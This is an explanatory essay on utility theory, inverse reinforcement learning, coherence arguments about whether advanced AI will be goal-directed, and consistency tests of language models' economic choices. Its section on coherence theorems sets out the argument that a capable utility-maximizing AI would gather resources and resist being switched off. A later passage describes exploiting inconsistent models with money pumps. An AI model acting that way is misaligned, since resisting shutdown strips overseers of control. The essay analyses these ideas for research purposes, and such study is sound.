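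I think another problem with the requirement is that it can empty the theory of content. If Maria's choices are cyclic because she reacts to what is next to the soup, "soup beside salad" and "soup beside pasta" have to be different options, and her choices are then no longer cyclic, as happened with Broome's Maurice. Thoma needs some restriction on which features may distinguish options, and beliefs alone don't provide one.

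Beck also argues that mental states explain something that summaries of choices can't. Suppose we observe a woman only on quiet days, when she always takes coffee over tea. A utility function that always ranks coffee higher summarizes those choices accurately but is wrong about what produces them, because she would take tea before an important meeting. Thoma counts hypothetical choices as well as observed ones, so she could also call the function wrong. The two views then disagree mainly about whether something beyond the choices causes the whole pattern.

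### Goals and errors in machine learning

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to program machines to work out what people want by watching them. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell started from a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation. They looked for a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, such that the policy earns the highest possible total over time. In every situation s, the observed action a* must satisfy

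Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a) for every other action a,

where Q is the total reward the agent can expect, with later rewards usually counting for less.

A reward of zero everywhere is the constant utility function again. It makes both sides zero, so any policy is optimal. Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring rewards that make the observed actions much better than the alternatives. Their method also assumes that the agent knows what its actions will do. If Maria is wrong about the labels on the pots, the method will give the wrong reward.

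Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped the assumption that the agent chooses well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), they split behavior into a reward and a planner, meaning whatever process turns the reward into actions. If Maria always takes soup, all of these explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Soup | She does what is best by her own lights |
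| To avoid soup | She does what is worst by her own lights |
| Nothing | She takes soup automatically |

More observations don't help, because we can extend each explanation to cover whatever Maria does next. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't reject the silly explanations for being too complicated either. If we measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out, the true explanation can't be much simpler than Maria's policy, because it is enough to compute that policy. But a few extra lines of code will turn a program for the policy into any explanation of the kinds in the table. The silly explanations are therefore at most slightly more complicated than the true one, and may well be simpler, because the true one has to include all of Maria's biases.

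A machine that adopted the second explanation would try to keep soup away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we can rule out that explanation only with assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, and that we can't get those assumptions from behavior alone.

Later work has made progress mostly by assuming part of the answer. Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch proved in 2021 that an agent's reward can be recovered up to a constant by watching it in sufficiently different environments, provided one knows how it turns rewards into choices. That largely solves Ng and Russell's problem but does not address Armstrong and Mindermann's. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found in 2024 that even slightly wrong assumptions about how the agent chooses can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

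Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings, and a rater may approve of a program because she wrongly believes it works. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Leon Lang and Patrick Forré proposed modeling what raters believe in order to infer what they value, and worked out when the ratings would still be ambiguous.

Jonathan Richens and colleagues reversed the inference the same year in *General agents contain world models*. They assumed that the agent's goals are known, because the experimenter sets them. They proved that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that we can extract this model from its policy. In a simple version with the sealed pots, if we already know that Maria wants soup and she takes the left pot, we can infer that she thinks the soup is in it.

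## Whether coherence theorems constrain the behavior of AI

Richens and colleagues could take their agents' goals as given, because the experimenters had set them. An older argument tries to show that any sufficiently advanced AI will pursue goals, whether or not anybody meant it to. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published a version in 2007, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended a similar one. In outline, it goes like this:

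1. An agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can be led through a series of choices that leaves it worse off by its own standards.
2. An advanced AI, or the process that produces it, will remove such weaknesses, at least the ones that humans could spot.
3. So an advanced AI will look to us like an expected utility maximizer.
4. Expected utility maximizers are goal-directed, which means that their behavior reliably steers toward certain outcomes across varied circumstances. A capable one will gather resources and resist attempts to switch it off, because both help with almost any goal.

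A coherence theorem is one that would support the first step, though people disagree about whether any exist. The third step faces an objection that economists have heard since the 1930s, that any behavior fits some utility function.

### The money pump

The usual argument for the first step is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that leaves it with less than it had at the start. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Suppose the agent starts with an apple and will pay a cent for any swap it prefers.

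| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Quince | 1 cent |
| 2 | Quince | Pear | 2 cents |
| 3 | Pear | Apple | 3 cents |

Suppose an agent with circular preferences starts with an apple and pays one cent for each trade. After three trades it has its apple back and is 3 cents poorer. After a thousand rounds it has lost €30 and gained nothing. The money pump index measures the inconsistency of real shoppers in much the same way. For AI, the money pump serves as an argument that an agent that avoids needless losses won't have circular preferences.

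The argument assumes that the agent cares only about fruit and money. Richard Ngo, who examined Yudkowsky's version in 2019, discusses a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. She has wasted $150 if she cares only about where she is, but not if she wanted a tour of the Bay Area.

### Twitching as utility maximization

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, generalized the traveler's excuse to all possible behavior. Take any policy, including one in which each action depends on the agent's whole history so far. Then define utility over complete histories:

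U(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a robot twitches left, right, right, left. There are 16 possible sequences of four twitches, and we give a utility of 1 to this one and 0 to the other 15. The robot's policy is then optimal, because no sequence has a higher utility. If the robot had twitched differently, we would have given the 1 to that sequence instead.

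Shah originally gave the agent 1 point for each step where it followed the policy. A researcher whose earlier paper contained the construction pointed out that this doesn't always make the policy optimal. Suppose the policy makes the agent press its own off switch on the third step, for a total of 3 points. If the agent skips the switch and then follows the policy for ten more steps, it gets 2 + 10 = 12. Shah had assumed that the agent runs forever. Rewarding only histories that match the policy at every step solves the problem.

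This is the most extreme form of fine individuation. A complete history never appears on two menus, so no choice can contradict another. A commenter on Shah's post points out that Dreier's 1996 paper on rational preference already contained nearly all of the technical content.

Shah's other examples include an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with the letter A. Both this agent and the twitching robot maximize expected utility in this sense, and nobody can exploit them, but neither is goal-directed in any ordinary sense. We might object that they aren't intelligent either, but Shah replies that the robot could contain a superb model of the world that has no effect on its twitches. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine. The case for expecting goal-directed AI then depends on facts about the people who build it, and Shah was arguing only against people who thought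 that intelligence was enough to make an AI goal-directed.

The construction also undermines a common worry about AI, that even a slightly wrong utility function could lead to disaster. If we take one history in which somebody stubs a toe and raise its utility from 0 to 1, the function is slightly wrong, but nothing terrible follows. The worry makes sense for an agent with a slightly wrong goal, but most utility functions over histories don't represent anything we would call a goal.

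This objection applies less to Omohundro's argument because, as Shah points out, it starts from goals. Omohundro defined an AI as a system with "goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world", and argued that it would turn these goals into a utility function. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy similarly interprets Yudkowsky as claiming that if an agent is goal-directed, expected utility is the right way to model it. On this reading, coherence arguments are about how to describe goal-directed agents, and we can't use them to determine whether an AI will be one. Shah thinks many readers came away believing the stronger claim, whatever Yudkowsky meant.

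### What the robot would have done

In a discussion under the post, a critic objected that Shah's construction works less well if we specify how a system would behave in other circumstances. Shah agreed that expected utility maximization is not vacuous in that case, but thought this made little difference to his conclusion. We can only learn such things by studying a particular system, he argued, and the argument he was criticizing relied only on the system's intelligence.

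To see how other circumstances can help, suppose a robot has two buttons and always knows which fruit each will deliver. We rewire the buttons between tests and allow the robot's utility to depend on both the fruit and the button it presses.

| Test | Left button | Right button | Robot presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple | Banana | Left |
| 2 | Cherry | Banana | Right |
| 3 | Cherry | Fig | Left |
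| 4 | Apple | Fig | Right |

These choices rank an apple from the left button above a banana from the right, that banana above a cherry from the left, that cherry above a fig from the right, and that fig above the original apple. If we rule out ties, no utility function over buttons and fruit fits this cycle. The hypothesis excludes only this cycle and its reverse out of the 16 patterns the robot's presses could form, and it would exclude nothing if there were only one test.

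The robot's choices can still be reconciled with utility maximization. The robot has to learn about the wiring somehow, perhaps from a label on the machine, and the label is part of its history. If we count "left button and apple under label 1" as a different option from "left button and apple under label 4", its preferences are no longer circular. So knowing what an agent would do in other situations gives the hypothesis content only if we also decide which differences the agent is not allowed to care about.

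### Thornley on incomplete preferences

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley instead attacked the first step of the argument, claiming that there are no coherence theorems. He argued that none of the theorems people cite states that an agent must either act as an expected utility maximizer or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

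| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences that satisfy four axioms, and only those, have an expected utility representation | Any mention of losses |
| Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results that also derive the agent's probabilities | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Degrees of belief that break the rules of probability expose an agent to bets it is sure to lose | Any restriction on preferences |
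| Complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy dominates maximizes expected utility for some probabilities | Support for complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Philosophers have used money pumps to defend each of these axioms, most thoroughly Johan Gustafsson in a 2022 book. But these arguments rely on assumptions about how agents behave when offered a series of trades, so their conclusions are not theorems.

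Thornley focuses on completeness, which Maria violated when she couldn't rank a job in Rome against one in Berlin, even when the Rome job paid an extra €100 a month. Thornley calls this a preferential gap rather than indifference.

A gap seems to allow a money pump. Suppose Maria has the better-paid Rome job. She swaps it for the Berlin job and then swaps that for the ordinary Rome job, each time accepting a job she doesn't rank below the one she has. She now earns €100 a month less. But unlike the agent with the fruit, she never preferred the new job to the one she had, so her preferences didn't require her to accept either swap.

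She can protect herself by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, she can't take the ordinary Rome job after giving up the better-paid one, so she stays in Berlin.

Thornley proves that this rule never makes such an agent act against her preferences if she ranks options transitively and can see which trades are coming. The rule could conflict with her preferences only if it forbade one job and left her with an even worse one. Both would then be worse than the job she originally gave up. Since she could see this in advance, she would not have given up that job.

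One objection is that nobody knows all the trades in advance. Thornley replies that we can blame any resulting loss on ignorance instead of on the agent's preferences. This reply works well for judging whether the agent is rational, but less well for predicting what an AI will be like, because a developer who penalizes losses in training may also penalize those caused by ignorance. Still, an agent without foresight can use the rule to avoid many bad trades, since it only has to remember what it has turned down.

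Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. An agent with preferential gaps can therefore resist those arguments too, at least in the form he gives them.

Thornley's claim that agents with gaps do not maximize expected utility is consistent with Shah's claim that a utility function can be fitted to any behavior. Shah's function fits everything Maria does by assigning 1 to the life she actually leads, but it does not represent the gap between Rome and Berlin. Thornley is concerned with her preferences between jobs, and no utility function over jobs can represent a gap.

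### A pressure toward coherence

The second step of the argument assumes that an advanced AI will get rid of its weaknesses. The philosopher Adam Bales has objected that coherence has drawbacks, which may outweigh the losses from being exploited now and then. To be sure that its preferences among 1,000 options contain no cycle, for instance, an AI would have to check nearly all of the 499,500 pairs. If it loses only 3 cents a year to a money pump, it would do better to ignore the problem. Shah also notes that an agent may leave a failure alone because it isn't worth fixing.

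AI Impacts lists four conditions that must hold for the threat of losses to change an agent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely losses must be large enough to matter, the prospect of loss must motivate it to become coherent, and it must be able to alter its own preferences. The third condition is not trivial, because an agent with circular preferences might reason that every trade in a money pump was an improvement, so losing the money was too.

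Katja Grace, that page's main author, nevertheless thinks Shah's objection proves less than people suppose. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) points out that a theory can matter without ruling anything out, if it makes some behavior more likely. She also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it really has. Inventing preferences that fit an agent's behavior doesn't show that the agent has them.

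In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't go in the morning. The program may have preferred exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it was built to value a gym membership, a better membership and the user's money, and it weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, then it is wasting money that it values, so both it and its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency.

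Grace compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one partner wants to go to the mountains and the other to the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over.

She then guesses that an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will more likely settle on exactly twelve than develop a passion for a particular sequence of trades. It will also work against itself less. So she expects that agents will usually become more goal-directed as they become more coherent, and that very few will end up like the twitching robot. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, but she notes that it can't be overwhelming, because people still make the choices that Allais described.

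Like Dietrich and List's, Grace's argument requires preferences to be more than patterns in behavior. Ngo replied that she hadn't explained what it would mean for a real agent to be an expected utility maximizer. Grace suggests in a footnote that something inside an agent may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This again describes behavior, and it is close to the definition of being goal-directed. Her argument is therefore best suited to agents that already have goals to some degree, as AI Impacts more or less concedes in its summary. It gives a reason to expect weak goals to become stronger, but has little bearing on a system that has none.

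### Caring only about outcomes

Most attempts to rescue the original argument limit what the utility function may depend on. The most natural limit lets an agent care about the state of the world but not how it got there. This rules out the traveler's excuse, since she ends up in San Francisco with $150 less.

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) prove a result of this kind. Their agent moves through a series of states, its action always determines the next state, and only the final state has value. Suppose a robot is in one of three rooms and has one move left, in which it can go to any room or stay where it is. A policy specifies a destination for each starting room, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 policies. If no two rooms have the same value, only the three policies that always lead to the same room can be optimal. If two rooms may tie, but not all three, 21 policies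 are optimal for some values.

The other six send the robot to a different room from each starting point. One of them keeps the robot where it starts. If it stays in the first room when it could have gone to the others, it must value the first room at least as highly as them, and the same goes for the second and third rooms, so all three must have the same value. Wentworth and Lorell set this case aside as trivial, much as economists use local non-satiation to exclude a constant utility function. Their proof doesn't use traders or money pumps, and they expect it to extend to agents that are only approximately optimal. The proof doesn't cover agents that are uncertain about which state they are in.

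The result depends on the robot valuing nothing before the end. If it also gets utility from staying still along the way, doing so can be optimal again. Wentworth and Lorell accept this, and conclude that coherence has consequences for agents that care mainly about effects far away in time or space. If no long-range goal fits a system's behavior, whatever it optimizes must be mostly near it in time and space.

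A commenter objected that this assumes the most important part, because nobody has shown that a superintelligent AI would care about distant outcomes. The reply was that a system which makes and carries out long-term plans must behave approximately as if it cares about them. The commenter answered that an AI could make long-term plans and have sensible preferences about money or energy without trying to get as much of either as possible.

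Ngo also thinks the restriction to states is too narrow. An author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, but the state of the world in any given year may not contain enough evidence to show whether she has succeeded. A musician may want to play a whole song, and would not be content to play only the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. People who want to keep their promises also care about what they promised in the past.

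Ngo finds that even when utility is defined over states, any behavior can still count as maximizing it. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything. If an agent may hold any beliefs about the effects of its actions, some strange belief will justify whatever it did. And an agent that travels in a circle never returns to exactly the same state, because its age and memories have changed. For utility maximization to rule out any behavior, we have to group states by the features humans consider important, limit indifference and require reasonable beliefs. Ngo sees no theorem showing that an AI must respect those limits, so he would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behavior and talk openly about goal-directedness, though that idea is vaguer.

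### Simple goals

We could instead allow any utility function but treat simple ones as more likely. A full description of Shah's function has to include the robot's whole policy. If the policy has no pattern, that description quickly becomes too long to store. If a robot receives one of two signals before each action, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sequences of 300 signals, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. We can predict a great deal about a strong chess program from only the goal "win at chess" and the rules of the game.

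One participant in the debate suggested that, for capable agents, utility theory amounts to the claim that simple goals explain their behavior better than simple policies do. This empirical claim could be false, and the writer admitted that the usual coherence arguments don't support it.

Requiring simplicity doesn't exclude Shah's examples either. A random number generator connected to some motors is a very simple machine, and "take the action that begins with A" is a very short rule, but both are easier to describe as policies than as agents with goals. Some human behavior also follows short rules, such as "never lie", that only a very complicated utility function over outcomes would reproduce. Shah does think that if programmers write an explicit utility function into a machine, the function will have to be fairly simple, and the machine will then probably be goal-directed.

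### Scarce resources and rewards for results

A more practical restriction is to specify a resource that the agent needs. The critic who raised the point about other circumstances gave the example of a bacterium swimming in search of food. It has limited energy, so a theorem about using energy efficiently yields predictions about its movements that could turn out to be wrong. Shah agreed that for a particular system like this it is often obvious what counts as a resource, and that coherence theorems then have content. He objected to applying them to an unspecified intelligent agent.

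Kosoy also thought Shah's objection is somewhat weaker if we restrict the rewards an agent may have, roughly so that the past matters only through what it implies about the future. But Kosoy doubted that von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework was right for studying goal-directed agents, and took Shah's result as a reason to look for better assumptions.

In a more recent comment under Shah's post, Yudkowsky replies that training should gradually remove circular preferences, including any supposed taste for histories that contain circular trades. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. If the score depends on later results, an agent that trades in circles loses pennies and scores worse than one that doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks natural selection removed circular preferences from animals in the same way.

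This is a much better argument than one from intelligence alone, but it has an extra premise. A respondent split it into two claims, first that the agent cares about outcomes, and second that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek resources and power. Coherence arguments bear on the second claim. The first needs other support, which might come from the way developers train AI. Shah later wrote that he had come to think reinforcement learning more likely to produce powerful AI than he had when he wrote the post, and that he therefore expected such AI to be goal-directed, though he wasn't certain.

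The same respondent illustrated the missing premise with a classroom stock market. The students don't care how much play money they finish with and only want the prices to be numbers they find funny, so nobody takes the many easy profits. Another commenter replied that those students would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who trade consistently. That is probably true if even a few players want the money. Competition can therefore favor coherent agents without anyone aiming at coherence, but we can't infer from this what any particular AI cares about.

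Training can only remove inconsistencies that affect an AI's score on its training tasks. If the AI never has to trade quinces during training, a circular preference involving quinces won't affect its score and may survive.

### Scoring a policy against a goal

All of these proposals treat goal-directedness as an intuitive idea. In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of it, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is based on how well one can predict an agent's behavior by assuming that it pursues a stated goal.

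The method starts from a utility function that the researcher supplies. For every level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, it finds the policy that achieves this level while being as random as possible in every other respect. For a single decision, such a policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to

e^(βQ(a)),

where Q(a) is the expected utility of the action and β measures how strongly the agent responds to utility. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. The score is

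the maximum over β of the average of [log π_β(a) − log(1/n)],

where π_β(a) is the probability that this policy gave to the action the agent took, and n is the number of available actions. A score of 0 means that the goal predicts the agent's behavior no better than guessing.

Suppose a robot can turn left or right. Each time, someone puts a piece of cheese on one side, equally often left and right, and the robot sees where it is. With logarithms to base 2, the highest possible score is 1.

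| Policy | Score for the goal "reach the cheese" | Score for the goal "turn left" |
|---|---|---|
| Always turns toward the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Turns toward the cheese four times in five | 0.28 | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 | 1 |

The figure of 0.28 comes from the policy that gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, since 0.8 × log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.28.

The score depends on the stated goal. The last robot ignores the cheese but is perfectly directed at turning left. If we allowed Shah's utility function as a goal, any policy without randomness would get the maximum score, so researchers have to limit the list of goals in advance. The score also depends on the range of tests. If the cheese were always on the left, "reach the cheese" and "turn left" would predict the same actions, and the last robot would score 1 for both.

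### The parallel with economics

The same assumptions determine how much utility maximization rules out in both fields.

| Debate about AI | Economics | What the hypothesis rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Utility may depend on the whole history | Every option has a date, so none recurs | Nothing |
| Utility depends only on outcomes | Utility depends only on a fixed list of goods, and more is better | Choices that no ranking of those outcomes or goods fits |
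| We know how the agent would act in other circumstances | We observe purchases on budgets that cross | Circles of choices, provided that the same options recur |

Assumptions from different rows exclude more behavior when combined. A fixed list of goods excludes little if budgets never cross, and knowing what a robot would do in other situations excludes nothing if its options never recur. The two fields have also found many of the same loopholes. Ngo's worry about indifference corresponds to Richter's problem with ties, the worry about odd beliefs to Hausman's point about Romeo, and the worry about states that never repeat to Hodgson's claim that no two choices take place in identical circumstances.

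The parallel is weakest where economists rely on convention, such as describing groceries by quantity. There is no agreed list of what an AI might care about, and an AI that acts in many settings may respond to features its developers never thought of.

On the other hand, an AI is much easier to test than Maria. She gets older, remembers what she ate yesterday and can face only one menu at a time. Developers can save a copy of a system and restore it before every question, so that it meets each menu in exactly the same state. A cycle in its choices then can't be due to tastes that changed between tests. Developers can also choose overlapping menus and ask the same question thousands of times.

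Repeated trials also let us test for Thornley's preferential gaps. Suppose copies of a system choose A half the time and B half the time. If the system is indifferent, adding a small bonus to A should make nearly all of them choose A. If they still split evenly, the system probably has a gap. The problem of describing the options remains, because two questions about A and B are still different inputs, and the system may react to the wording.

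Developers also know how they trained the system, whereas no economist has a record of everything that shaped Maria's tastes. If they rewarded a robot for reaching cheese, they have a reason to put cheese on the list of goals before looking at its choices. But the rewards don't determine what it learned. If the cheese was always on the left during training, the robot would have earned the same rewards whether it learned to reach the cheese or just to turn left. The developers can move the cheese to find out which it learned.

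## Consistency tests on language models

Researchers can give a language model, a program that generates text, a budget test written in ordinary words. The prompt gives the model a role, the prices of some goods and an income, and the model replies with how it would divide the money. After the model has answered for enough budgets, the researchers check its answers for violations of GARP and calculate the CCEI, as they would for Maria. No goods are delivered, so the data are only statements about what the model would buy.

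Chen, Liu and colleagues ran the first such test in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023). They tested GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, telling it to act as a human decision maker and choose what it liked most. In each run, the model made 25 choices, each time dividing 100 points between two goods at random prices. They did 100 runs for each of four pairs of goods and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. The table shows average CCEIs.

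| Choice between | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money in one of two equally likely events, or in the other | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today, or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself, or for a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat, or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

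In the original version, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs for each pair of goods satisfied GARP exactly. The test had high power against random choice, since 99.9 percent of uniformly random choosers would fail it.

But GPT-3.5 may have passed by following a rule of thumb. Chen and colleagues estimated a utility function for each pair of goods, and all four came out close to √a + √b, where a and b are the quantities of the two goods. The human estimates differed much more from one pair to the next. Someone with the utility function √a + √b divides her points between the goods in proportion to how many units of each one point buys. If one point buys 3 units of the first good or 1 unit of the second, she spends 75 points on the first and 25 on the second. The prompts stated prices as the number of units that one point buys, so a model could get nearly the same results by splitting 100 in proportion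 to the two numbers in the prompt, whether those numbers referred to tomatoes or to a stranger's income.

Using only two goods also limits the test. With two goods, any choices that satisfy WARP also satisfy SARP, so the test doesn't separately check whether the model avoids longer preference cycles. Adding goods would fix this but would lower the test's power unless the number of budgets also rose. Adding budgets is much easier with a model than with a student.

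### The same budgets in other words

Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt to state prices as the number of points that one unit costs, instead of the number of units that one point buys. The budgets were the same, but the average CCEI fell to between 0.70 and 0.90. In another version, the model had to pick one of 11 bundles on the budget line, and its scores fell to between 0.78 and 0.91. People's consistency also fell, but by less.

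Limiting the model to a list of 11 bundles makes the test slightly unfair, because a bundle can fit the budget without being on the list. The rewording introduces no similar unfairness. We also can't remove the violations by counting goods under the two wordings as different options, because every budget in a run used the same wording.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the model fell back on phrases common in its training text. The phrase "equal split" would lead it to the middle of the budget line, and "all or nothing" to the first or last option on a list. But a model that always split its points equally would satisfy GARP, so if they are right, this model must have split them equally only some of the time.

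### Gambles

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether several families of models satisfy the expected utility axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, by counting how often their answers complied. Models that answered immediately often failed to meet even basic requirements, while those that wrote out their reasoning first complied more often.

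One reason may be that the reasoning models calculated expected values. Tak and colleagues closely examined Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. When it reasoned before answering, it nearly always took the option with the higher expected value in money, so it would choose a 10 percent chance of $100 over $5 for certain. Anyone who always maximizes expected money satisfies all four axioms. Experiments have shown that people don't always do this, but maximizing expected money describes this model's choices between simple gambles quite well.

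The model's preferences were easy to change. When a prompt told it to feel mild fear, it never gambled, however good the odds, yet its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. A consistency test can therefore miss most of a change that would matter greatly to someone whose savings the model managed.

Other results are mixed:

- Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3. The models generally satisfied transitivity, and the only violations came from versions that Meta had trained further to chat or follow instructions.
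- Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) repeated many experiments that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs.
- Mantas Mazeika and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models largely satisfy the expected utility axioms, and concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. Some of these values were unappealing. Andrews considers the strength of this finding contested, because Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar found substantial incoherence when they stress-tested models' preferences in 2026.

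Inconsistent models can also cost their owners money. Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) showed how to exploit such models, using money pumps against circular preferences and Dutch books against incoherent probabilities. Their remedy was to correct the model's answers after it gave them. A money pump works only if the model makes trades and does not detect that it is back where it started, so the danger is greatest for models that handle each trade in a separate conversation.

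### Reading utilities from inside a model

With people, we have to infer the strength of a preference from their choices. With some language models, we can look inside. Before writing each piece of text, which programmers call a token, a model gives every possible token a score. It then picks token i with probability

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ),

where uᵢ is the token's score and τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Economists have long used the same formula for people whose utility has a random part. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, therefore treat the scores for the answers "A" and "B" as utilities. If A scores 2 points more than B and the temperature is 1, the model is e² or about 7.4 times as likely to answer A.

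This formula fits any set of scores. Within a single prompt, every language model therefore maximizes a random utility of this kind, and its ranking of the options is transitive by construction, as Buchanan and Foster point out. The hypothesis has empirical content because it also requires an option to keep the same utility from one prompt to the next.

They tested that requirement on 12 models that answer without reasoning first. Anyone can inspect the scores of seven of these models. For the other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they mostly estimated the probabilities by asking the same question many times. Each question offered investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk.

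Many models favor an answer because of where it appears in the list. To remove this effect, Buchanan and Foster asked each question twice, swapping the portfolios the second time. Suppose A's score exceeds B's by 3 in the first layout, and B's exceeds A's by 1 after the swap. The preference for the portfolio first labeled A is (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2, and the advantage of the label A is (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1.

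| Test | Result for the 12 models |
|---|---|
| Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | Always |
| Preferences change smoothly as a portfolio gradually improves | Always |
| Rankings of three portfolios are transitive | 96 to 100% of the time for 11 models, 86% for Claude 4.5 Haiku |
| Treats two identical portfolios equally (1 means equal probabilities) | 0.00 to 0.84 |
| Odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third, worse than both, joins the menu (1 means no change) | 0.12 to 0.92 |

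On the last test, a model scores 0.5 if the worse portfolio changes the odds between the other two from 1:1 to 3:1. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' choices reflect the economic content of a menu but also depend on features that should be irrelevant. The models usually rank portfolios consistently, but the strength of their preferences changes with the presentation.

The high transitivity scores are averages over two layouts, but someone who asks a model for investment advice normally asks once. For the seven models they could inspect, Buchanan and Foster also counted how often the model gave the same letter in both layouts, which means position decided the answer. This never happened when one portfolio was better in both respects. It happened in 14 percent of pairs where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42 percent where the two portfolios had equal estimated utility.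 Position hardly matters when the portfolios are equally good, but in some of the 14 percent it could change what an investor ends up with.

When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to reason first, the position effect became about three times as large or more, and in one model it changed direction. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning makes models comply better with the axioms. Together, these results suggest that reasoning helps models calculate but does not necessarily make them indifferent to layout. This is only a guess, however, because the experiments used different models and questions.

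### Training a model to be consistent

Andrews proposes using these tests to train models as well as to evaluate them. Developers train a model by adjusting it to reduce a measure of error, and they could add a penalty for violating an axiom:

1. Generate many budgets with random prices.
2. Ask the model to divide its income under each one.
3. Calculate the CCEI of its answers.
4. Add 1 − CCEI to the measure of error.

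A model that made the purchases in Maria's second dataset, which have a CCEI of 0.8, would get a penalty of 0.2. The method needs no human ratings, because nobody has to tell the model which bundle to buy. By Afriat's theorem, a model's answers satisfy GARP if and only if they are consistent with maximizing a utility function in which more of some good is always better. A model that satisfies GARP has therefore passed every test of this kind of utility maximization that those answers allow.

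Andrews also proves that the exact ties that can prevent the CCEI from detecting a violation have zero probability if prices are drawn independently at random from continuous ranges, the model spends its whole income, and each choice depends only on the current budget.

A similar penalty applies to beliefs. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and a 60 percent chance of no rain. A bettor can sell it two tickets for €0.60 each, one that pays €1 if it rains and one that pays €1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects €1.20 and pays out €1 whatever happens. Andrews sets the penalty at the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake, which here is 0.1. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti implies that the penalty is zero only if some probability distribution fits all the model's answers.

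A language model's beliefs and preferences can each be coherent without fitting together. Andrews cites a 2026 finding by Yamin and colleagues that the probabilities language models state do not fully explain their decisions. Andrews therefore suggests a third penalty, based on Echenique and Saito's condition for expected utility with unknown probabilities, which tests beliefs and preferences together. Andrews knows of no one who has applied this test to a language model. The test would count aversion to unknown odds as a violation, and Tak and colleagues found this aversion to be very strong in Qwen3-4B. Some people might want a system to be cautious in this way, so Andrews also points to weaker axioms that allow it.

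Aguiar and Kashaev find the proposal attractive in theory but raise three objections. The penalty could disturb training in unexpected ways, someone has to decide how much weight to give it, and the CCEI depends a good deal on how the researcher designs the test. They prefer to put consistency into the training data, as they did with their artificial consumers.

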